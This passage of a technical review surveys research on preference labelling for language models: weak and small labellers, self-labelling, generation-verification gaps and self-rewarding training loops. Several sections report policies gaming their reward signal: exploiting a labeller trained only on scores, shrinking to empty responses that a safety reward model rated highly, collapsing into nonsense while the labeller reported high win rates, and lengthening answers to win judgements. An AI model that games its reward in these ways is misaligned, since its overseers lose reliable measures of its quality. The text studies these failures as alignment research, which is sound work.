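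Size matters much less when the labeller has first learned the task from human labels. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, a 2022 Meta model with 125 million parameters, as the labeller. They split about 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies, which people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, into two parts. They trained OPT-125M with DPO on the human labels in the first part. In the second, they replaced the human labels with OPT-125M's, which preferred the reply with the higher DPO score. They then trained much larger policies on the new labels and compared them with policies trained on the human labels for the same pairs.

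A separate reward model scored the finished policies. Those trained on OPT-125M's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and often better, both within the OPT family and for Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Tao and Li also trained one policy, OPT-1.3B, with labels from three different labellers: the smaller OPT-125M, a labeller made from the policy's own base model, and Llama-3-8B, a newer model from a different family. All three gave nearly the same result after the same training.

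GPT-4 sometimes did worse than OPT-125M in this comparison. GPT-4 was only prompted, while OPT-125M had been trained on thousands of choices by the same pool of crowdworkers. GPT-4 was far more capable in general, but general capability isn't enough to predict which of two acceptable replies a particular group of crowdworkers will choose.

The small labeller's errors also tended to fall on pairs whose replies were close in quality. Its labels matched people's on only 60.6% of pairs, which makes $2p-1$ equal to 0.21. The separate reward model scored the replies that people chose an average of 1.52 points above the ones they rejected. If OPT-125M's errors had been random, the gap for its labels would have been about 0.32 points (0.21 × 1.52), but it was 1.23. Where OPT-125M and people disagreed, the people's choice scored only 0.36 points higher on average, and OPT-125M's choice scored higher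 in 44.3% of cases. Agreement can therefore badly understate the value of labels when the errors fall on close pairs.

One reason for caution about the finding that size hardly matters is that the test was not very sensitive to label quality, so it could have missed a real difference between labellers. Tao and Li trained one policy only on the OPT-125M labels that contradicted human preferences. Its score still rose from about 2.2 to 4.0, compared with 4.8 for the policy trained on all of OPT-125M's labels, so labels that were all wrong by human standards produced more than two-thirds of the improvement. Much of that gain probably came from an earlier step, in which the policy learned to imitate the chosen replies, because even the worse of two replies is a usable example of how a chatbot answers.

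Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found that how a small labeller is trained matters more than a modest difference in size. They trained two models on the same kind of dialogue data by three methods. The first two methods leave the model as a text generator and infer its preference from the probability it assigns to each reply. The third uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train the model to output a score, like an ordinary reward model. The table shows label agreement.

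| Labeller | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 50.8% | 52.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.4% | 52.6% | 63.2% |

Learning to output a score beat the next best method by more than 10 points, while the Qwen model gained nothing from being four times as large. Tao and Li had reported 60.6% for OPT-125M using fine-tuning followed by DPO, well above the 52.1% here, so training details evidently matter too.

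Afzali and colleagues also gave more weight to labels in which the labeller was more confident. The weight is $2\sigma(\Delta)-1$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the labeller's scores for the two replies. Since $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the labeller's own estimate of the probability that its choice is right, this is the same $2p-1$ as before, but calculated for each pair. A label with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8.

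In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled preferences for training Qwen2.5-14B, a policy 28 times its size. A separate reward model scored the finished policy's responses higher than those of its starting version 75.6% of the time, averaged over three datasets. The figure was 74.8% without the weights and 73.7% with human labels. Each result comes from a single run, so gaps of a point or two could be chance, but the small labeller's labels worked at least about as well as human ones. However, the labeller's skill came from the tens of thousands of human comparisons used to train it.

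### When labels make up for weak demonstrations

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the policy on demonstrations, example responses for it to imitate. In many open datasets from 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 supplied the preference labels, so the policy could not learn from GPT-4 until preference training. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested whether the labels added anything that better demonstrations would not.

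They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families in several ways:

- Demonstrations from GPT-3.5 on all the prompts.
- Demonstrations from GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's labels on the other 90%. (In an earlier check, using more than 10% of the demonstrations had made little difference.)
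- Demonstrations from GPT-4 on all the prompts, with no preference labels.
- Demonstrations from GPT-4 on 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's labels on the rest.

GPT-4 then compared each policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding GPT-4's labels to GPT-3.5's demonstrations typically raised the win rate by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B gained much less. Results like this had made AI feedback look powerful, but training on GPT-4's demonstrations alone did as well or better for every base model. Once GPT-4 had written the demonstrations, its labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4 as demonstrator, labeller and evaluator.

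Sharma and colleagues concluded that virtually all of the gain from the preference stage came from using a labeller stronger than the model that wrote the demonstrations. GPT-4's labels helped a lot when GPT-3.5 had written the demonstrations, but hardly at all when GPT-4 had written them. GPT-4 was unrelated to the Llama and Mistral policies in both cases, so being a different model from the policy can't explain the difference.

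In a simulation, training on accurate preference labels produces a worse policy than imitating a stronger teacher. The simulation has 100 possible responses, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile and a student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's responses. Another starts as the student and learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's responses, labelled using the true ranking. The second policy improves but remains well below the first, because its pairs rarely contain a response as good as the teacher's. In the real experiments, the labeller could also choose only between the two replies it received. One came from the demonstrator and the other from the policy, so when GPT-3.5 was the demonstrator, its replies limited what GPT-4 could reward.

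The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4 may favour policies that imitate its own text, as the *Preference Leakage* results would suggest, which could inflate the scores of policies trained on its demonstrations. But the policies trained on its labels had the advantage of learning its preferences directly. The pairs also came from a fixed collection, so the policy never received labels on the better responses it learned to write during DPO. Sharma and colleagues think AI feedback could achieve more with a wider range of responses and accurate labels, and they don't extend their conclusion to human feedback.

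### Teaching the policy's own model to judge

If a stronger labeller helps because of what it can judge, a developer might be able to transfer that ability to a weaker one. Ye and Benton tried this in their experiments with Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-8B, where Claude Opus was the expert. They measured success by the share of the *performance gap* that a method recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score with the method}-\text{starting score}}{\text{score with Opus as labeller}-\text{starting score}}.$$

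Opus supplied all the scores in this formula. The whole gap was 18 points for Haiku and 39 for Qwen3-8B.

| Labeller during training | Haiku 4.5, research plans | Qwen3-8B, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's original model | 39% | 8% |
| The same model with a rubric from the expert | about 35% | up to 35% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on the expert's assessments | 100% | 80% to 100% |

Haiku's original model was a fairly useful labeller for Haiku. But training against it soon started to lower the expert's score, so Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps so they could stop training in time. Even the 39% therefore depended on some help from the stronger model.

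The expert model drafted the rubrics after comparing its own assessments with the weaker labeller's. The rubrics helped Qwen3-8B a good deal but didn't help Haiku. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may gain less from such explicit guidance.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The labeller learned to reproduce the expert's full assessment of a response, including the reasoning and the final score, and received fresh examples as the policy changed. For Haiku, this recovered the whole gap with about a tenth as many expert assessments as direct training. The lighter of two versions still began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 after every 250 training steps. Qwen3-8B needed about a third as many assessments as direct training to recover the whole gap, or a twentieth to recover 80% of it.

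The expert's written feedback was important. When Ye and Benton trained a Qwen3-8B labeller only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy learned to exploit the labeller within 200 steps after each update. A labeller trained only on the written feedback did as well as one trained on both.

They also give a simple account of why an imperfect labeller can help at all. Let $R_{\mathrm{exp}}$ be the expert's score for a response and $A_{\mathrm{weak}}$ the amount by which the weaker labeller's score exceeds its average for that prompt. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the expected change in the expert's score is roughly

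$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\mathrm{exp}}\,A_{\mathrm{weak}}\right].$$

If the weaker labeller's scores correlate positively with the expert's, training on them should improve the policy by the expert's standard. This applies only while the correlation holds on the responses the policy is currently writing. The correlation weakened as training went on, and the expert's score sometimes fell even while the correlation was still positive. Agreement on early responses therefore doesn't show how long a labeller will remain useful.

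In the Haiku experiment, Ye and Benton started with the policy's own model as the labeller and ended with one of the same size and lineage that was as effective as Opus. Its weights now differed from the policy's, but the important change was what it had learned about judging research plans. The evidence is limited because they ran each method only once or twice.

### Where weak labellers fail

A weak labeller can harm the policy as well as slow its progress. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) mainly studied which response pairs are worth labelling, but they also trained the same policies with labellers of very different strength. The policies wrote new responses throughout training, and the labeller compared them. The researchers then used seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check whether the policies had kept their general abilities. The table shows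 the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training for harmlessness on randomly selected pairs.

| Labeller | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa reward model | −11.54 | −5.33 | −12.35 |
| Beaver-7B | −1.25 | +0.02 | −9.55 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | +0.20 | +1.18 | +0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.06 | +0.48 | +0.33 |

The DeBERTa reward model is the smallest and oldest of the four. On average, it preferred the trained policies' responses to those of the starting versions 74% to 98% of the time, which would look like success to anyone using it as the evaluator. But some of the policies had stopped making sense. When asked what naphthalene does, one replied that an election had not been rigged. For Llama and Gemma, the losses varied widely between runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed.

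A large labeller was not enough to prevent failure. Beaver-7B, a reward model built to judge safety, is nearly as large as the Skywork model. In one run with Gemma-2B as the policy, the responses became shorter until every sampled response was empty, while Beaver's estimate of the win rate rose above 70%, presumably because an empty response is harmless. The task also mattered, since Llama-3.2-3B gained 2.24 points on the general tests when DeBERTa labelled for helpfulness.

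Relatedness doesn't explain the pattern either. DeBERTa was unrelated to all three policies and damaged all three. The Skywork model, which is built on Qwen3, was related to only one policy, and none of the three lost accuracy.

Once a scorer is competent, making it larger brings smaller gains. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average on five tests, mostly of reasoning, rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger. When the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt during training instead of four, the gap between the two narrowed to 0.6 points. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, the policy did clearly better when trained with the smaller reward model. Hou and colleagues suspect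 that the larger one had learned the noise in the human preference data.

They also kept a 32-billion-parameter reward model fixed and varied the policy. The average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for one with 200 billion. Larger policies may have had less room to improve. Or the reward model may no longer have been able to tell their good answers from their bad ones, in which case the labeller's capability relative to the policy's is what matters.

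### Strength and difference

When a developer replaces self-labelling with a larger outside model and the policy improves, these experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from the labeller's better judgement rather than its outside view. PaLM 2 L was more accurate than PaLM 2 XS and less swayed by the order of the responses, although both came from the same family. GPT-4's labels helped when it was stronger than the demonstrator, and a labeller built from Haiku could match Opus once it had learned from Opus's assessments. Better judgement explained the advantage in each case, and a developer can sometimes get it by training or informing the labeller already in use.

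Matching a related and an unrelated labeller for label agreement doesn't control for which pairs they get wrong. Both can be right on 78% of pairs but make different errors, and the errors that matter most are those the policy shares.

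## Why a model can improve on labels from its own checkpoint

A model often improves when it trains on its own preference labels, even though those labels come only from its weights and the prompts it receives, and so seem unable to teach it anything. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this doubt to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that self-training cannot create information that the model doesn't already contain.

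The theorem limits how much information is available, but using that information can still take work. Anyone who knows arithmetic has all the information needed to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but finding them takes a while, whereas checking that 89 × 97 works takes seconds. Huang and colleagues suggest that language models contain similar "hidden knowledge". A model may write a good answer only occasionally but recognise one when it appears. The labels record which answers the model recognises as good, and training on them makes it write such answers more often.

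### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into something measurable. Let $f$ be the model that writes responses and $J(f)$ their average quality, such as the share that are correct. A judge $g$ gives each response a score $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 if the judge accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying $f$'s probabilities by these weights, and rescaling them to add up to one, gives a new distribution of responses, $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting improvement:

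$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big)-J(f).$$

In self-labelling, $g$ and $f$ are the same model. Suppose it answers 40% of attempts correctly and, as a judge, accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 32 of the 40 right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 answers it accepts, 64% are right, so the gap from the original 40% is 24 percentage points.

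More generally, let $a$ be the share of attempts that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $e$ its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

$$a'=\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)\,e},$$

which is higher than $a$ whenever $t$ is higher than $e$. The judge only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual premise as stronger, namely that models verify answers strictly better than they generate them. The arithmetic doesn't require that. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and judges with the same rates as before, only 79% of its verdicts are correct, but 96% of the answers it accepts are right. In practice, though, the mistakes of such an accurate model are likely to be subtle, and it would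 probably accept more of them.

Pairing an accepted answer with a rejected one also turns the verdicts into preference labels. In the first example, the accepted answer is right and the rejected one is wrong in about 54% of these pairs. The reverse is true in 6%, and in the remaining 40% both answers are right or both are wrong. So when exactly one answer is right, it is the accepted one about 90% of the time, even though the model that made the label usually gets the question wrong.

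### How the judgement gets into the writing

Huang and colleagues call the training process *sharpening* because it concentrates the model's probability on the responses that the model already rates highest. In most of their theory, the rating is simply the log of the probability that the model gives to the whole response.

A model needs training to write its most probable response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts an answer one way with probability 0.6 and another way with probability 0.4. The first opening leads to ten different answers, each with a total probability of 0.06. The second nearly always leads to the same answer, which has a total probability of 0.36, and occasionally to another with a total probability of 0.04. A model that picks the most probable token at every step takes the first opening and misses the most probable answer. For long responses, finding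 the most probable one can be computationally intractable, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known solution, which multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them. If the reward $r$ is the log-probability under the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

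With $\beta=1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results. This raises the probability of the model's most probable answer from 0.36 to 0.78, even though the calculation uses only the model's original probabilities.

The same solution shows how much the judge's verdicts change the policy. If the model that is right 40% of the time gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects, the trained policy is right 51% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 58% with $\beta=0.5$. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, accuracy approaches 64%, the accuracy of the accepted answers. This is an ideal case, since real training can fall short of the solution or exploit errors in the judge that didn't matter at first.

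To test sharpening, Huang and colleagues had each model write 50 responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the most probable one. They compared the result with the original model picking the most probable token at each step. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% in relative terms on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 12% on logic questions, but by only 2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on MATH, with a large margin of error. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose models and tasks where picking the most probable response had already worked well, and reported the best checkpoint from each run. In other cases, picking from more responses lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide to correctness or because the most probable responses were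 short ones that skipped the reasoning.

### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of pretrained models, mainly on GSM8K and MATH. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged every one. On these tests the smallest models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. So did Llama-2 7B, which is larger but had comparatively little pretraining. These models answered some questions correctly, but their verdicts didn't help pick out the correct answers.

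Among more capable models, the gap in percentage points didn't grow steadily with pretraining compute. A model that already answers 95% of questions correctly can't gain more than 5 points, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. For the model that goes from 40% to 64%, the relative gap is 24/60, or 0.4. When the judge reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, roughly in line with its logarithm, which means more capable models removed a larger share of their own errors.

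When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger with a more capable judge and smaller with a more capable writer, whose mistakes were harder to spot. A model could also widen the gap on its own answers by combining several methods of judging them. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three methods tested raised it to 3.7 points, with no change to the model's weights.

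Getting better at answering doesn't automatically make a model better at judging its answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems did not improve their ability to check their own solutions, but training them to check their solutions improved their ability to solve problems, on several benchmarks by about as much as ordinary training.

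A model may not benefit from its own verdicts either, even when a task is much harder to solve than to check. Sudoku is a standard example of such a task. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, and only the largest models benefited from their own verdicts. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the solutions it accepted were correct. The 7-billion-parameter model in the same family gained nothing. The researchers suspect that most models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked Sudoku.

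Factual questions seem to leave little room for a model to be better at judging answers than at producing them, since it either learned a fact or didn't. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, Qwen-2 models of four sizes gained less than one point from judging their own answers, although the largest answered 41% correctly.

Newer work shows that models can recognise facts they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models from four families invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease. All the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. With enough training, this gap closed for most of them. Further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts faster than the ability to confirm them.

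Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. But when judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, 87% of those it accepted would be right.

A model probably wouldn't judge its own answers that well, because the researchers made the incorrect scores by altering correct ones, whereas a model's own wrong answers were already plausible enough for it to generate. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues, who used the models' own answers, found almost no gap. Their questions may also have been mostly about facts that the models had seen either very often or hardly at all. Davidson and colleagues did not train any model on its own verdicts, so it is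 unclear how much self-labelling could improve factual recall.

### Training with a labeller of the same size

Most preference labels concern questions with no single right answer, such as which of two summaries is better. Davidson and colleagues class such judgements separately, as aesthetic, and compare them to recognising great prose without being able to write it. Response quality is harder to measure for these questions, so the evidence has to come from training a policy and asking people whether it improved, as Lee and colleagues did in two experiments.

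In the summary experiment, human annotators preferred the trained policy to its starting version 68% of the time when the labels came from PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy, and 71% of the time when they came from the much larger PaLM 2 L.

The small labeller shared the policy's base model but had different fine-tuning, so it may have learned something about good writing from its instructions that the policy had not learned from Reddit summaries. The experiment shows that the labeller doesn't have to be larger than the policy, but it doesn't show that a model can improve on labels from its own checkpoint.

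In the experiment on helpful dialogue, the policy improved without help from a stronger model. An identical copy of the starting policy scored the responses directly during training, and annotators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. Policies that learned through a reward model won 63% of the time with labels from PaLM 2 L and 64% with human labels. We can't conclude that the small model was the better labeller, because its scores went directly to the policy, while the other labels were used to train a reward model.

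Longer responses are unlikely to explain the whole result. Lee and colleagues estimated what the win rates would have been if both policies' responses were equally long. On this task, the win rate for PaLM 2 L's labels fell only from 63% to 61%.

The copy stayed frozen, so it kept scoring by the original standard as the policy changed. Training loops that also update the labeller can behave quite differently.

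A little of the guidance also came from outside the model. The labeller's prompt included a human-written instruction to rate helpfulness and honesty, which the policy didn't see when it answered. At the end of each run, Lee and colleagues picked the final policy from four high-scoring checkpoints, using an off-the-shelf model's judgements and their own reading of a dozen examples. Choosing among four checkpoints can add only a little, but it means the result didn't depend on the labeller's scores alone.

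### Why worse labels cost so little

In the summary experiment, replacing PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS lowered label agreement by 15 points but the win rate by only 3 points. The table also includes the results for human labels.

| Source of labels | Reward model's agreement with people | Win rate against starting policy | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
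| PaLM 2 L | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| People | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

A model can improve on labels from its own checkpoint partly because random errors average out over many labels, and partly because the labels PaLM 2 XS chose by position were probably close to 0.5, so they had little effect on the reward model. The reward model agreed with people 66.4% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the labels it was trained on, even though the labels were probably tested on easier pairs.

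The win rate depends only weakly on label quality. Replacing the small model's labels with human ones raised the reward model's agreement with people by 13 points but the win rate by only 5. Mediocre labels were evidently enough to produce most of the improvement that people noticed.

Some of that improvement came from longer summaries, which grew from an average of 132 characters to 164 with PaLM 2 L's labels. After the correction for length, the policies trained with the two PaLM 2 labellers had the same win rate. The correction is rough, but it suggests that training on even a weak labeller's preferences can make a policy write longer summaries, and that the added length accounts for a good part of the 68%.

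The difference between 68% and 71% could also be due to chance. Lee and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.07, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the two labellers were equally good. That misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it doesn't show that the labellers were equal. The p-value implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about six points in favour of the large labeller. Win rates also varied between evaluations. In a separate test of prompts, a policy trained with the same labeller and prompt as the 71% policy won only 67% of the time.

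That test of prompts is also evidence that label quality matters. The two prompts differed by only 2 points in label agreement, yet annotators who saw both policies' summaries together preferred those from the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time. Against the starting policy, the two had won 67% and 63% of the time, so the direct comparison made the difference easier to see. Lee and colleagues didn't compare the policies from PaLM 2 XS and PaLM 2 L with each other, and a direct comparison might well have shown a clearer advantage for the larger labeller.

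The small labeller was also more closely related to the policy, but averaging, length and chance are enough to explain the small difference.

### What a model's own labels can't add

Self-labelling has two requirements: the policy has to write a good response at least occasionally, and the labeller has to recognise it. Huang and colleagues express the first as a *coverage coefficient*,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

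where $y^\star(x)$ is the response that the model rates highest. If that response has a probability of 1 in 20 on every prompt, the coefficient is 20, and if it has a probability of one in a million, the coefficient is a million. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of responses a sharpening method has to sample grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. Methods that deliberately explore unusual responses can do better, but only under extra assumptions about the model.

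Coverage is often good. With 50 attempts, nearly all the models Huang and colleagues tested wrote at least one correct answer to most questions. Recognising a correct answer is often harder than producing one, especially on difficult questions. If a model is right on 5% of attempts and accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, only 12% of the answers it accepts are right.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse self-labelling does than labelling based on the true answers. The researchers used logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Google's Gemma 3 models wrote solutions to puzzles with two or three people and judged each solution several times. The researchers then used DPO to train the models on pairs of accepted and rejected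 solutions. For comparison, they trained the same models on pairs labelled with the true answers. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles with two to eight people after one round of training.

| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own labels | True-answer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

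The two larger models' own labels gave them about 60% of the benefit of true-answer labels. The smallest model got almost none, and its 8.4% was the best result from four settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be. With the other three settings, its accuracy fell below the starting level. Qwen2.5-7B also gained little from its own labels, going from 17.3% to 19.4%, while true-answer labels raised it to 30.6%.

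The verdicts behind these gains could be poor. In one check, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma accepted 26 of 50 right solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones. At those rates, a label on a pair with one right and one wrong solution would favour the right one only about 60% of the time, though the sample is too small for an exact figure. Labels this noisy can still help when there are enough of them and the errors don't follow a pattern.

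Qi and colleagues also found evidence of sharpening. After self-labelling, the models were more likely to solve a puzzle on a single attempt, but the share of puzzles they solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed. They had become more reliable on puzzles they could already solve some of the time, including puzzles larger than those in the training data. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5%.

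The largest model got closer to the limit when it could revise its work. When a model rejected one of its solutions, it tried again, and if it accepted the new version, the two solutions became a training pair. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached 52.8% accuracy, almost as high as with true-answer labels. The 1-billion-parameter model often turned correct solutions into wrong ones, and its accuracy stayed at 7.8%.

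Self-labelling helped less with open-ended problems. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma was trained on its own labels for a broad collection of reasoning questions, including proofs. Its accuracy on a set of MATH problems then rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, but its accuracy on GSM8K didn't improve. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones.

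Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat self-labelling as one of several ways to make a model's behaviour consistent with its own judgements. In their view, such training doesn't need to teach new behaviour, because it constrains behaviour the model can already produce. But if the model consistently accepts a mistaken answer more readily than the right one, this training makes the mistake more frequent.

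Outdated facts are a likely source of such errors. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated version of an invented fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Such a model might correctly name Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president and still approve the answer "Jacob Zuma". If it labelled its own responses, it would probably not mark the outdated answer as worse.

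## What happens when the labeller is updated along with the policy

A labeller that is a frozen copy of the policy keeps the same standards while the policy improves. A developer can instead update the labeller too, so that better judgement produces better labels, which train a better policy. Errors can also build up, because each new set of labels comes from a model that the previous set helped train.

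### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built such a loop with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained Meta model. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contained a response, a short assessment and a score. A model wrote the assessments, and the researchers kept only those whose scores matched the order in which people had ranked the responses. They called the resulting model M1. Each later round had five steps:

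1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every response out of five, with one point for each of five criteria. It does this three times, and the average is the final score.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Prompts on which these scores are equal drop out.
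5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which becomes both the writer and the labeller in the next round.

M1 labelled 3,964 pairs to train M2, and M2 labelled 6,942 to train M3. Only two of the three iterations Yuan and colleagues describe used the model's own labels, because the first was ordinary fine-tuning. The labeller stayed fixed within each of these two rounds and changed only once, between them.

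| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Response length relative to M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments on 805 prompts, and longer responses probably account for some of the increase. However, the researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and ranked the models in the same order. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning than in other categories. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9% between M1 and M3.

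Most of the improvement in judging came before the loop began, when fine-tuning on the judging examples raised agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-labelled rounds added only 3 points, some of which could be chance, since the test covered about 190 prompts with two or three ranked responses each. Still, judging did not get worse, even though the new training pairs contained no examples of it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows instructions to judge better.

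"Self-Rewarding Language Models" argues that a frozen reward model is a bottleneck because it can't improve during training. But the paper's main experiment has no run in which the first labeller, M1, labelled the pairs for both rounds, so it doesn't show whether updating the labeller helped. The training also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when each round should stop.

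### Training the judge as well

In this loop, DPO directly rewards better writing but not better judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third task, in which the model compares its own judgements. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every response 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the response whose scores varied most and had the model compare its judgements of that response in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The judgements that did best and worst in these comparisons formed a preference pair for training the judge.

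They also tried to stop responses from growing longer. When several responses scored near the top, they chose the shortest, and when several scored near the bottom, they rejected the longest. The table compares their method with the original self-rewarding loop, using the same length rule in both. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo and are corrected for length.

| | Self-rewarding | With judge training |
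|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The original loop had nearly stopped improving by round 4, as the researchers had expected. The benefit of judge training is less clear. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, but the gap with the original loop was largest in the fourth. This could be a delayed benefit or partly chance, since gaps of a point or two are within the margin of error on 805 prompts.

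An outside labeller did no better here. SPPO, a similar method that also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reached 38.8% with a separate reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a more basic problem with the loop. A model trained by DPO can rank two responses by judging them directly or by comparing their DPO scores, which measure how much more probable training has made each response relative to the reference model. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B using the self-rewarding recipe, the two rankings disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as expected by chance.

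The disagreement included pairs from the round the model had just finished. On those pairs, the DPO score usually matches the training labels, which came from the previous version of the model. So the new judge's labels differed from the old one's about half the time. If the new judge was right, the model had just trained on poor labels; otherwise, the next round's labels would be poor.

To reduce the conflict, Zhou and colleagues added a loss that pulls the two preferences together when at least one is confident, and ran DPO only on pairs where the two agreed. They report a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate. But the two preferences can agree on a wrong label, for example because both tend to favour longer responses, and the researchers needed a separate penalty to counter this tendency.

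### What the 2026 theory proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why repeated self-labelling can succeed. Its labeller scores each response by the log-probability the current policy assigns to it, rather than writing a verdict. Most of the sharpening theory of Huang and colleagues uses the same score.

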